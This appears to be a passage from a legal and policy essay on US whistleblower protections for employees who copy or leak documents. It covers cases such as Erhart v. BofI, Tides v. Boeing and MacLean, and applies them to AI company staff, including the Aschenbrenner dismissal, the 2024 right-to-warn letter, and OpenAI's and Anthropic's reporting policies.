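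New Jersey has been more generous to employees who copy documents. Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at the engineering company Curtiss-Wright, believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her. She copied more than 1,800 pages of personnel records and gave them to her lawyers, and later gave them the man's performance appraisal. The company fired her after one of the lawyers used the appraisal to question the man under oath. The trial judge told the jury that the company could dismiss Quinlan for taking documents but not for her lawyer's use of the appraisal in the lawsuit, and the jury found for her. In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated the verdict.

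That court weighed factors much like the Sixth Circuit's. It also considered whether the disclosure had unduly disrupted the employer's business and how good a reason the employee had for copying a document instead of describing it or requesting it in the lawsuit. The distinction between taking and using documents gives employees uncertain protection. An employee must take a document before her lawyer can use it, and an employer that discovers the copying early can dismiss her before any protected use begins.

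### Whether the employee had another way to preserve the evidence

The judges in Niswander's case thought she could have written notes of the incidents, but they disagreed about how much that should matter in other cases. Judge David McKeague thought that an employee who can preserve evidence without breaking the company's policy must do so, whatever else is in her favour. Judge Ronald Gilman, who had written the main opinion, would not go that far. He gave the example of an employee who reasonably believes she is being discriminated against and takes confidential papers to a lawyer for advice.

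Gilman's position suits safety reports better. Niswander was a party to a lawsuit and could use discovery to demand documents from the company. An employee who reports a dangerous model to an official has no such right. The official may have power to demand the test report, but someone has to persuade him to open an investigation and tell him what to ask for. The employee could give him the report's title, date and location on the company's server so that he can demand it. This is the most cautious course, and it works if the official acts quickly and the company keeps the file. She may still breach a broad confidentiality agreement, which can also forbid her to describe the document.

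An employee can better defend copying documents if someone with authority asked for them or if she had reason to fear they would be destroyed. In *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016), a worker had forwarded company documents to a home email account she shared with her husband. The appeals court accepted that this would not have justified dismissing her. She had sent only relevant documents, she reasonably feared that colleagues would shred them, and the company's general counsel had told her to gather information to support her complaint.

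### *Erhart v. BofI*

Erhart joined the bank BofI in September 2013 and signed an agreement not to disclose its trade secrets or confidential information. He began to suspect that the bank was hiding problems from its regulators. In February and March 2015 he took home about 500 pages of documents, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023). On 5 March his supervisor resigned without notice during a regulator's inspection. Erhart called the regulator the next morning, and the regulator's lawyer asked him to bring any files he had. He could not copy documents from the bank's laptop to a disc, so he sent them from his personal email account. For safekeeping, he also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers. He opened some documents on his girlfriend's computer.

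The bank dismissed him that June, and in October he sued it for retaliation. *The New York Times* reported the suit the next day, and the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30%. The bank sued him within days.

In 2017 Judge Cynthia Bashant considered separately, for each thing Erhart had done, whether whistleblower law could give him a defence to the bank's claims. She ruled that the bank could not enforce the agreement against what he told federal officials. For the copying, she adopted the exception that the Ninth Circuit had left open in Cafasso's case. Erhart would have to show that removing the documents was reasonably necessary to support his allegations, and a jury would normally decide that. He said that he had chosen each document because it related to an allegation and had opened it properly during his audits. The judge had seen lists of the files and thought that many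 appeared relevant.

The judge said the agreement would also be unenforceable against him for what he sent his mother, if a jury found that he had sent her relevant information because he reasonably feared the bank would destroy it. Nothing suggested that his mother stood to gain from the spreadsheet, and she had not passed it on. The statutes he relied on would not protect any leak to the press. He could put confidential information in his public complaint only where he reasonably needed it to make his case.

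The three-week trial took place in 2022. *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2023) records that the jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, including its contract, conversion and two computer-access claims. The jury found that the bank had retaliated against Erhart in violation of federal law and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, and awarded him $1 million. It awarded him another $500,000 for defamation because the bank's chief executive had told investors that Erhart was incompetent.

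The verdict is the best result for an employee in any of these cases, but it does not settle the law on copying. Jurors do not give reasons, so they may have thought the copying was reasonably necessary or only that the bank had not proved its claims. The bank's appeal did not raise the question of whether the copying was reasonably necessary. The Ninth Circuit's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025) upheld the awards in an opinion that does not bind later courts and dealt only with Erhart's claims. The "reasonably necessary" test for copying therefore still rests on a remark by the appeals court in 2011 and a trial judge's ruling in 2017.

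### One test report or a whole code repository

Suppose the employee with the report on the model's help with weapons suspects that her company has deceived its customers about the model's safeguards, and she copies the report. In a second version of the case, she downloads the company's whole code repository, which holds its software and the history of changes to it, because she thinks the proof must be in there somewhere. In both versions, she gives the material only to her lawyer, for a report to the state attorney general.

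| Factor | One test report | Whole code repository |
|---|---|---|
| How she obtained it | She opened it with her own login as part of her job | Her login may work, but her job did not require a bulk download |
| Relevance | It contradicts what the company told customers | A few files may bear on the safeguards, and most do not |
| Amount | One document, which she has read | More code than she could have read |
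| Recipient | Her lawyer, then an official | The same |
| Another route | She could describe it, but the official would have only her word | She could copy the relevant files or list them for investigators |

The employee with the test report has a good case that she acted reasonably, and she could strengthen it by leaving out the working prompts. Her employer could still sue her for breach of contract, and might win in a state whose courts follow the stricter view.

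The employee who copied the repository is in a position close to Cafasso's, even though she told only her lawyer. The company would say that she had taken the tools of its business, which a competitor would pay for, and she could not explain why she took most of the files. If the company had switched off a safeguard in its code, she might well need code to prove it, and she could copy the file that controls the safeguard and the record of who changed it.

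The number of pages or gigabytes copied is a less useful measure of harm for AI companies than it was for Cafasso's employer. A model's weights may be a single file, and taking that file could harm the company more than losing tens of thousands of pages of office documents. The file would also be almost useless as evidence to an official without the computers and staff to run the model. A court that considered what was in the copied files, as the Sixth Circuit did, would probably treat the weights as the worst thing an employee could take.

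### The cost of defending a counterclaim

Erhart's verdict came seven years after the bank sued him. The law firm Proskauer reports that the court awarded him $2.4 million in attorneys' fees in September 2023, which gives some idea of what the case cost to fight. The appeal lasted until February 2025, and the bank asked the Supreme Court to take the case later that year (BofI, *Supplemental Brief*, 2025). Erhart did not recover lost pay because he had failed to give the bank an estimate of it during discovery.

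In 2017 the bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, also sued Erhart personally in a state court. Erhart had suspected Garrabrants of evading tax and disguising sales of his shares, and the documents he gave the regulator included Garrabrants's tax forms and bank records. The jury found that Erhart had been whistleblowing in good faith and that Garrabrants's information was material to the whistleblowing, but it still found Erhart liable. It awarded Garrabrants $1,500 for invasion of privacy and one dollar on each of two claims under the state's penal code. The penal code claims allowed the judge to add $1,314,260 in attorney fees, and Erhart also owed about $66,000 in costs.

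The California Court of Appeal reversed the whole judgment in December 2023 and sent the case back because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury on several points. One instruction required Erhart to prove that he reasonably believed the data would be lost or destroyed unless he removed it. The appeal judges found no legal support for that requirement. This helps California employees who copy a document because an official will need it, even if they have no particular reason to think it will be destroyed. The case also shows why it is safer to leave personal information out of a report where possible, since the person it concerns may sue even if the company does not.

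BofI separately sued Erhart's mother and his former girlfriend. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury in his own case could hear about those lawsuits as evidence of the bank's hostility towards him, but could not compensate him for the distress they caused. An employer that sues a whistleblower's family may therefore strengthen the whistleblower's case.

A counterclaim against a whistleblower is not necessarily retaliatory. BofI had a real interest in protecting customers' social security numbers, and some of its documents remained in Erhart's personal email account until about November 2021. But an employer can impose most of the cost of a lawsuit on the employee even if it loses. A judge could protect the information early by ordering the employee to secure or return the copies, with a set preserved for investigators. Postponing the claims for damages until the retaliation case is over would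 keep the employee from having to pay for two legal fights at once.

### The SEC rule against impeding reports

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) restrains employers even before they go to court. It forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, and it specifically bars enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such communications. Judge Bashant relied on the rule when she held that BofI could not use its agreement to punish Erhart for what he told the SEC.

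The rule begins "No person", so it applies to private companies as well as publicly traded ones. If an AI developer that raises money privately told its investors that its safeguards worked while holding a report that they did not, an employee could report her suspicion to the SEC, and the company could not lawfully threaten to enforce her confidentiality agreement for doing so.

The rule also protects only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it does not cover a report to a state attorney general or a warning about a danger that has nothing to do with investors. It refers to communicating and does not mention copying. Judge Bashant treated those as separate questions. The bank could not enforce the agreement against Erhart's reports to officials, but Erhart still had to justify taking the files. An employee who describes the test report to SEC staff is better protected than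 one who downloads the contents of a server and sorts through them later.

### Trade secret suits between AI companies

Companies are suing over trade secrets more often. Mondaq's count works out to roughly 950 cases a year over the first ten years of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and federal trade secret filings reached a record in 2025. The best-known AI cases are suits between competitors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through employees hired away from xAI, and Apple has also sued OpenAI. Neither case concerns a whistleblower, but both show that AI companies are willing to sue over what departing staff take with them. An employee who downloads files shortly before leaving may at first look much like one about to join a rival.

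A federal court dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in June 2026, holding that passive receipt of a secret was not enough to make OpenAI liable. The same reasoning could help someone who receives a secret from a whistleblower. For example, a researcher at an outside evaluator who is unexpectedly emailed a developer's test report has done less than a company that hires an engineer, and she could argue that receiving the report was not misappropriation.

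She would have less protection if she acted on the report. Disclosing or using a trade secret can itself be misappropriation, so she could be liable for publishing the findings or building a test from the method. If she asked the employee for more documents, it would be hard to argue that her role was passive. If her organisation has signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, she may also have duties under it, however the report reached her. Her safest course is to stop reading once she sees what the document is, keep it from colleagues and ask a lawyer whether to pass it to an official. The federal immunity covers disclosure to the lawyer and to the official if she meets its conditions.

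## Disclosures to the press: Boeing, the air marshals and Facebook

American law protects a newspaper that publishes a leaked document much more than the employee who leaked it. The newspaper can rely on the First Amendment's guarantees of free speech and a free press. Those guarantees restrain the government, so they do not stop a private company from firing an employee for talking to a reporter. The employee needs a statute for that protection, and most whistleblower statutes cover only disclosures to the recipients they list.

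### The Boeing auditors

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann joined Boeing in January 2007 to audit the computer controls behind its financial reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires publicly traded companies to assess such controls every year. Both men complained to managers that they felt pressured to rate the controls as effective, and that outside contractors were helping to design the same controls they audited.

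A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left messages for Tides and Neumann in April, and neither man answered at first. In late May she came to Neumann's home uninvited, and he described the pressure. She asked whether he knew of any serious unreported flaws, and he could not name one. Tides contacted her in July, after a poor performance review, and forwarded work emails and internal documents. Boeing found the messages by monitoring the men's computers and dismissed both that autumn for releasing company information.

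Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud and certain other frauds to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. The Act also protects an employee who causes information to be provided to these recipients, and the auditors argued that a newspaper story may do that. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Judge Silverman (2011) wrote that their reading would protect almost any disclosure to anybody and make the list pointless. Congress could have named the media, or protected "any disclosure", as it had for federal employees.

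The Ninth Circuit judges did not ask whether the auditors had behaved reasonably, so someone who had leaked one well-chosen page about a proven fraud would also have lost. *SOX Protection Does Not Extend to Media Leaks, Ninth Circuit Rules*, by Keating and Green of the employers' law firm Littler, nevertheless presented the decision as a court curbing inappropriate conduct.

The National Whistleblowers Center had argued that a separate paragraph of the Act might cover press disclosures, but the judges declined to consider this because the auditors had not relied on that paragraph. The Whistleblowers Blog therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the Act can never protect going to the media. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in October 2011, according to the employment lawyer Michael Arnold's *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*.

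The ruling matters to employees of publicly traded AI companies. Suppose the employee with the test report believes that her company has misled investors about its model's safeguards. The Act forbids her employer to punish her for telling the SEC or a senator. If she also tells a newspaper, she keeps her protection for the earlier report, but the company can argue that it dismissed her for talking to the newspaper. It would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even if she had not made the earlier report, and a written policy against unauthorised contact with the press, like Boeing's, would help it do so.

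### The air marshal

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, one of the armed officers who guard passenger flights for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In July 2003 the agency briefed its marshals about an al Qaeda plot to hijack airliners, perhaps before the end of the summer. A few days later it sent him a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August.

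MacLean thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required a marshal on every high-risk flight. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), a supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent at the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, said nothing could be done. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. After the story came out, several members of Congress criticised them, and within 24 hours the TSA had put the marshals back on the flights. The agency later learned that he was the source and fired him in April 2006.

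As a federal employee, MacLean could invoke the Whistleblower Protection Act. It protects "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whoever receives it. It excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for reasons of national defence or foreign affairs. The TSA had issued regulations against revealing where marshals were deployed, and MacLean conceded that he had broken them. The justices had to decide whether a regulation counted as "law".

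All nine justices agreed that a regulation did not count as "law" under the Act. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" when describing the violations an employee may expose, but only "law" in the same sentence when describing the disclosures it would not protect. Chief Justice John Roberts added that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the Act by issuing a rule against whistleblowing, even though Congress had passed the Act because it did not trust agencies to police themselves.

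The government also relied on the statute that required the TSA to write the regulations. Roberts, writing for seven of the nine justices, replied that the statute itself prohibited nothing, because it left the agency to decide which disclosures would harm transport security. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, disagreed on this point alone. She thought the prohibition came from Congress, because the statute said that the agency "shall" prohibit harmful disclosures. She added that a small change in the statute's wording would probably have reversed the result.

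MacLean's victory does not protect employees of AI companies, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal employees and applicants for federal jobs. Congress has also exempted the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies. A federal employee who tests AI models at an agency the Act covers could use the ruling, but it might not protect her if she gave a reporter a developer's trade secrets. A federal statute, not just a regulation, penalises officials who release companies' secrets without authority, so a court might find that disclosure "specifically prohibited by law". She would be safer telling the reporter about the danger without revealing the company's methods.

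### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a former data scientist and product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. CBS News describes one from July 2019, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", about a dummy account that a researcher set up to follow Facebook's suggestions. Within days, Facebook was showing the account only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content.

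Journalists have given different accounts of whom Haugen told first. Nieman Lab lists *The Wall Street Journal*, whose series began in September 2021, then the television programme *60 Minutes*, Congress and the SEC. But the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the ‘Facebook Papers’?* (2021), published on 25 October, describes disclosures to the SEC over several months, so the agency would have had some of the material by the time the series began, or soon after. Nieman Lab may have been giving the order in which the public heard about each recipient, since the SEC filings became widely known only around the day of her Senate testimony, when Hendrix (2021) reported them in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*.

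Frances Haugen's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid gave the SEC the fullest version of the Facebook documents. They sent Congress copies with the names of Facebook users and lower-level employees blacked out, and 17 American news organisations reviewed those copies. Fortune (2021) reports that a separate group of European outlets also received redacted copies, and that some of the documents went to the attorneys general of California, Vermont, Tennessee, Massachusetts and Nebraska. The redactions protected people's privacy but were not meant to protect Facebook's commercial secrets.

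Haugen's legal protection depended on who received the documents. Her complaints accused Facebook of misleading investors, so Sarbanes-Oxley covered her reports to the SEC and Congress. The federal trade secret immunity could cover confidential disclosures to them and to the state attorneys general. Neither law covered what she gave to newspapers. Facebook could have tried to sue her for breach of contract over those disclosures, but it does not appear to have done so. A lawsuit would have kept the documents in the news and let her lawyers demand more documents from the company.

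Facebook's parent company, Meta, was less restrained with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical book about it, than with Haugen. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta enforced an arbitration clause in Wynn-Williams's contract to bar her from promoting the book, so another employee who copied Haugen's approach could not count on the same restraint.

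Haugen's complaints have had less visible effect at the SEC than in the states. The Washington Post's *Frances Haugen’s lawyers accuse Facebook of misleading investors* describes two more complaints, about climate and covid misinformation. The SEC does not appear to have brought a public case based on any of her complaints. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Meta over harm to young users, one of the subjects she had raised.

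### What the publisher risks

In 1993 somebody illegally recorded a mobile phone call between Gloria Bartnicki, a negotiator for a Pennsylvania teachers' union, and the union's president, who talked about blowing up the front porches of school board members. A local opponent of the union received the tape anonymously and passed it to a radio host, who broadcast it. Bartnicki sued both men under wiretapping laws that forbid people to disclose a call they have reason to know was illegally intercepted.

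The Supreme Court ruled against Bartnicki by six votes to three in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bartnicki v. Vopper* explains that the majority would not let the government punish innocent third parties to discourage illegal interception. According to Shoop's *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2002), the holding applies only if the publisher had no part in the interception and acquired the recording lawfully, and the information is true and of public concern. Two of the six justices, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to limit it further to cases like this one, in which the conversation revealed a threat of physical harm. The majority needed their votes, so the protection may be narrower than the main opinion suggests.

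A newspaper that received the AI test report without asking for it would have a good argument even on Breyer's view, because the report concerns a threat to people's lives. Its argument would be weaker if a reporter had asked the employee to copy files. The Court also expressly left open whether the government could punish the disclosure of trade secrets.

A federal trial judge in Michigan had already dealt with trade secrets in a case about Robert Lane, a student who ran a website about Ford. Anonymous sources, probably current or former employees, left documents at his house and in his truck. In July 1999 he published material about quality problems in a Mustang engine and about Ford's plans for fuel economy and emissions. When Ford told him it would sue, he posted about 40 more documents, some highly sensitive.

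In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), Judge Nancy Edmunds thought Lane had probably violated Michigan's trade secret law, because he knew that the sources of some documents were breaking a duty to Ford. She still refused to forbid him from publishing. The First Amendment allows a "prior restraint", an order that stops publication in advance, only in exceptional circumstances, and the federal appeals court above hers had held in 1996 that a company's commercial interests did not justify one. Ford gave up its appeal, according to *Ford abandons appeal in Internet publication of company documents* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2000).

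Lane's victory was limited. Ford could still seek damages under Michigan law. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ford Wins Order to Shut Web Site Over Trade Secrets*, Lane said a suit for money meant nothing to "a humble man like myself", but a newspaper with assets would have to take the threat more seriously. Lane had also agreed to a court order not to infringe Ford's copyrights, which would keep him from reproducing many of its documents in full.

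The ruling gives even less protection to the person who supplies the documents. Edmunds noted that a court may stop someone from revealing secrets in breach of an employment contract, so an AI company could obtain an order against its employee even when it could not get one against the newspaper. She also left in place a requirement that Lane identify the source of each document by name or description. Lane testified that he did not know who his sources were. A reporter who does know may have some legal protection for her sources, but it varies by state.

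### Whether the law should protect going to the press

Companies and governments have good reasons to exclude reporters from the protected recipients of disclosures. A regulator can investigate a trade secret without destroying its value, but publication gives it to every competitor, and few employees could compensate the company for the loss. An employee may also have misunderstood what she saw. In MacLean's case the government warned that secrecy would depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know why the agency had made a given decision. Roberts called such concerns legitimate but left them for Congress and the President to address. An AI tester might similarly not know that another team had already fixed the flaw she found.

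Journalists do some checking, as when the Seattle reporter pressed Neumann for examples. But they cannot order a company to hand over the rest of the evidence, and a website like Lane's may have no editor.

Publication can also create the danger that the employee wants to prevent. Any hijackers who read MSNBC's story learned that marshals would be missing from cross-country and international flights. The TSA could restore the marshals within a day, but an AI company cannot recall a published prompt that gets its model to help build a weapon. This is a strong reason not to protect the publication of working prompts, but a weaker reason to keep the test's result secret. The government distinguished between revealing that marshals would be absent from important flights and revealing which flights. Similarly, an employee can tell a reporter the test's result without revealing the prompt.

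The best argument for protecting press disclosures is that officials sometimes do nothing. MacLean tried two officials, but a news story changed the TSA's decision. He could have written to a member of Congress instead of going to the press, but a private letter might not have produced the same pressure in time. The argument is stronger for AI, where a dangerous release may break no law and an official who believes the employee may have no power to stop the release. Transformer observes that the public and regulators may be able to learn only from insiders whether companies are keeping to voluntary safety standards.

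One compromise is to protect public disclosure only as a last resort. AI company employees proposed this in their 2024 right-to-warn letter, and European Union rules do it under certain conditions. Gitau and colleagues want something similar in the pending federal bill. MacLean would probably qualify for protection, since he had already gone to his supervisor and the inspector general and the threat was only weeks away. Tides and Neumann probably would not, because they had complained inside Boeing but had not gone to a regulator. Haugen's case would be harder to decide, because the SEC had little time to act before the first stories appeared.

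The main difficulty with such a rule, as her case also suggests, is that agencies often investigate in confidence, so an employee may be unable to tell whether the agency is working on her report or ignoring it. Congress could require an answer by a fixed date, but even a month would be too long if the company planned to release the model in a week. The rule would therefore need an exception for imminent danger, and the employee would have to judge whether the danger was imminent. If the rule protected only a description of the danger, and not disclosure of the prompts or the company's methods, a wrong judgment would do less harm.

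## OpenAI in 2024: a dismissal for leaking and the right-to-warn letter

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed a researcher who had sent a planning document to three people outside the company, a much smaller disclosure than Frances Haugen's. Two months later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let their staff warn outsiders about risks without fear of punishment.

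### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Woo and Palazzolo of *The Information* first reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for alleged leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The reporters relied on one unnamed source and could not say what either man had allegedly leaked. OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Neither report includes Izmailov's account.

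Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023 he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later there was what he described as a major security incident, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board pressed management about security, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

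The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner had spent a day writing down ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. He shared the document with three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal at OpenAI then. He first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and the researchers could not open the document's link to internal slides. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

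Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon. If the line contained only that, it could hardly be a trade secret. But the outsiders may have learned something new about OpenAI's plans from the part about preparedness, and a confidentiality agreement could still cover that information. Only someone with the document could tell whether he had removed everything sensitive.

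He said the company also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and of discussing with outsiders his view that the government would take over AGI development. He said a company lawyer had asked whether he was loyal to OpenAI and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign a staff letter calling on the board to resign. If he reported the questions accurately, the company distrusted him over much more than the document.

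Aschenbrenner said the company told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because it had already warned him over the security memo. An OpenAI spokesperson said the concerns he raised were not the reason for his dismissal, NDTV reports. Both statements could be partly true if managers objected to him bypassing them rather than to what he wrote.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI accused him of leaking and fired him, and he agrees that he shared the document. Three people familiar with the memo confirmed its existence to Reuters, whose November 2026 story in The Indian Express gives the memo's title as "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Neither his account of what OpenAI told him when it warned and fired him nor the company's denial has independent support. OpenAI did not respond to questions for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.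 In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi thought the story looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but reminded readers that they had heard only one side.

Even if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, the law may not have protected him. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code requires a suspected violation of law, and poor security at a private company may not be one. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 federal law that protects people who report securities violations, does not cover someone who reports only inside the company. Bullock and Arnold explain that the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings about security vulnerabilities that could let foreign countries steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. It would probably protect him for the memo to the board, but not for the document he sent to outside researchers.

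OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner equity worth close to $1 million if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. He later started a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025). A colleague who needed the money might have signed, and the public would then have heard neither side of the dispute.

### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

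The signatories argued that companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from filling the gap, and ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal conduct when many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they have already earned.
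2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with any of those recipients or with the public, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected".
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

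The third principle concedes a lot to companies because it applies its trade-secret condition to every recipient, including regulators, even though the federal immunity already covered some confidential reports to them. Under this principle, an employee could tell the public that her company's model helps people build weapons, but she could not expect protection if she published the testing method.

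The fourth principle goes further because it covers "confidential information", though the signatories did not say whether that includes trade secrets. The letter makes most sense if the third principle governs ordinary criticism and the fourth is for emergencies, when an employee may have to reveal something secret to make a warning credible. Even then, the signatories accepted that the employee should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

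The signatories also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. But the company ran it, and the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation, so by their standard employees could still go straight to the public.

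### Who decides what is confidential

A company might object that employees would decide for themselves whether a process had failed and which secrets they needed to reveal. Aschenbrenner checked his document for sensitive material, but OpenAI still found a line it considered confidential. An employee may not know which details would help a competitor, and a foreign intelligence service could combine a harmless-looking detail with others it had already stolen. Transformer writes that executives rightly fear giving staff freedom to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

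Leaving this decision to the company creates the opposite problem, because the company can call almost anything confidential and has a reason to do so when the information is embarrassing. Employees also cannot follow a rule that the company explains only after dismissing them. If Aschenbrenner's version is right, OpenAI identified the confidential line only after he asked what he had leaked.

The independent organisation described in the letter could help if it were allowed to judge both the danger and the need for secrecy. It would have to protect what it received at least as well as a developer does, since spies could target it too. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, offers a more limited service, Third Opinion, which lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts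 may be able to tell an employee whether her worry is reasonable, but she would still need a lawyer to advise her on whether she may hand over a particular document.

The worry about foreign states does little to justify restricting reports to boards and officials. An employee stealing for a foreign government does not need a reporting channel, and using one would draw attention to him. Transformer also suggests that reliable internal channels can make employees less likely to take their documents elsewhere.

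### Permission to talk to regulators

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that older company agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The SEC had already sanctioned the engineering company KBR in 2015 under Rule 21F-17, its ban on impeding reports, over a confidentiality statement that required employees to get prior permission.

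Requiring employees to ask the company's permission can defeat a report even if the company always says yes, because asking identifies the employee and tells the company what investigators may soon want to see. One of the whistleblowers said the contracts sent a message that the company did not want employees talking to federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, but it had not yet published that policy.

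### What the companies' policies allow

In October, OpenAI (2024) published a policy that directly addressed the complaint. Employees could report concerns and "provide documents or other information" to the SEC, two federal labour agencies or any other agency that enforces laws, at any level of government. The policy did not mention Congress, outside evaluators or the press. Inside the company, employees could go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line.

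The policy was less useful for reporting dangers that didn't involve breaking a rule. It described AI safety concerns as violations of law or company policy, and it referred complaints about product launches to the teams that managed them. The employee with the test report might therefore have had to take her complaint back to the people who had approved the release.

OpenAI (2026) fixed much of this in a revision dated 12 January. An AI safety concern now includes any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers or society, even if no rule is broken. The compliance team reviews such concerns and can take them to senior management or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees may also report to Congress or the California Attorney General without telling the company first.

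However, the new policy is less explicit about documents. The 2024 version expressly let employees give them to agencies that enforce the law. The revision refers to reporting concerns and providing information, and it classes taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system as theft "unless protected by law". The employee can tell Congress what the test found, but she has to work out for herself whether a statute protects her if she also hands over the report.

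Unauthorised disclosures to third parties, including leaks to the media, count as misconduct. In a statement published with the revision, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, and gave national security as a reason. Only an appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. OpenAI therefore recognises something close to the letter's fourth principle where European law requires it, but has not extended it to its American staff.

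AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and found that the revision fully or partly addressed eight, although OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when it received them. AIWI doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promise not to retaliate in court where no statute supports it, because American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. The policy also does not explain how an employee who disagrees with the outcome could appeal.

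Anthropic published a policy a little over a year after OpenAI's first one, and it covers much less. It tells staff how to internally report suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and safeguarding powerful models. In its first assessment, AIWI stressed that this was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. The policy offers little help to an employee worried about a danger that the scaling policy does not address.

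Both companies have done more to meet the letter's first principle. AIWI reports that OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from new contracts and released most former employees from old ones. Anthropic removed such terms from its standard agreements. Staff can now criticise the companies more freely, but their confidentiality agreements still determine what they may reveal.

### Staff warnings about OpenAI's security

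Others at OpenAI shared Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. According to the Reuters story in The Indian Express, which drew on five people familiar with the matter, staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed environments) where researchers test new models.

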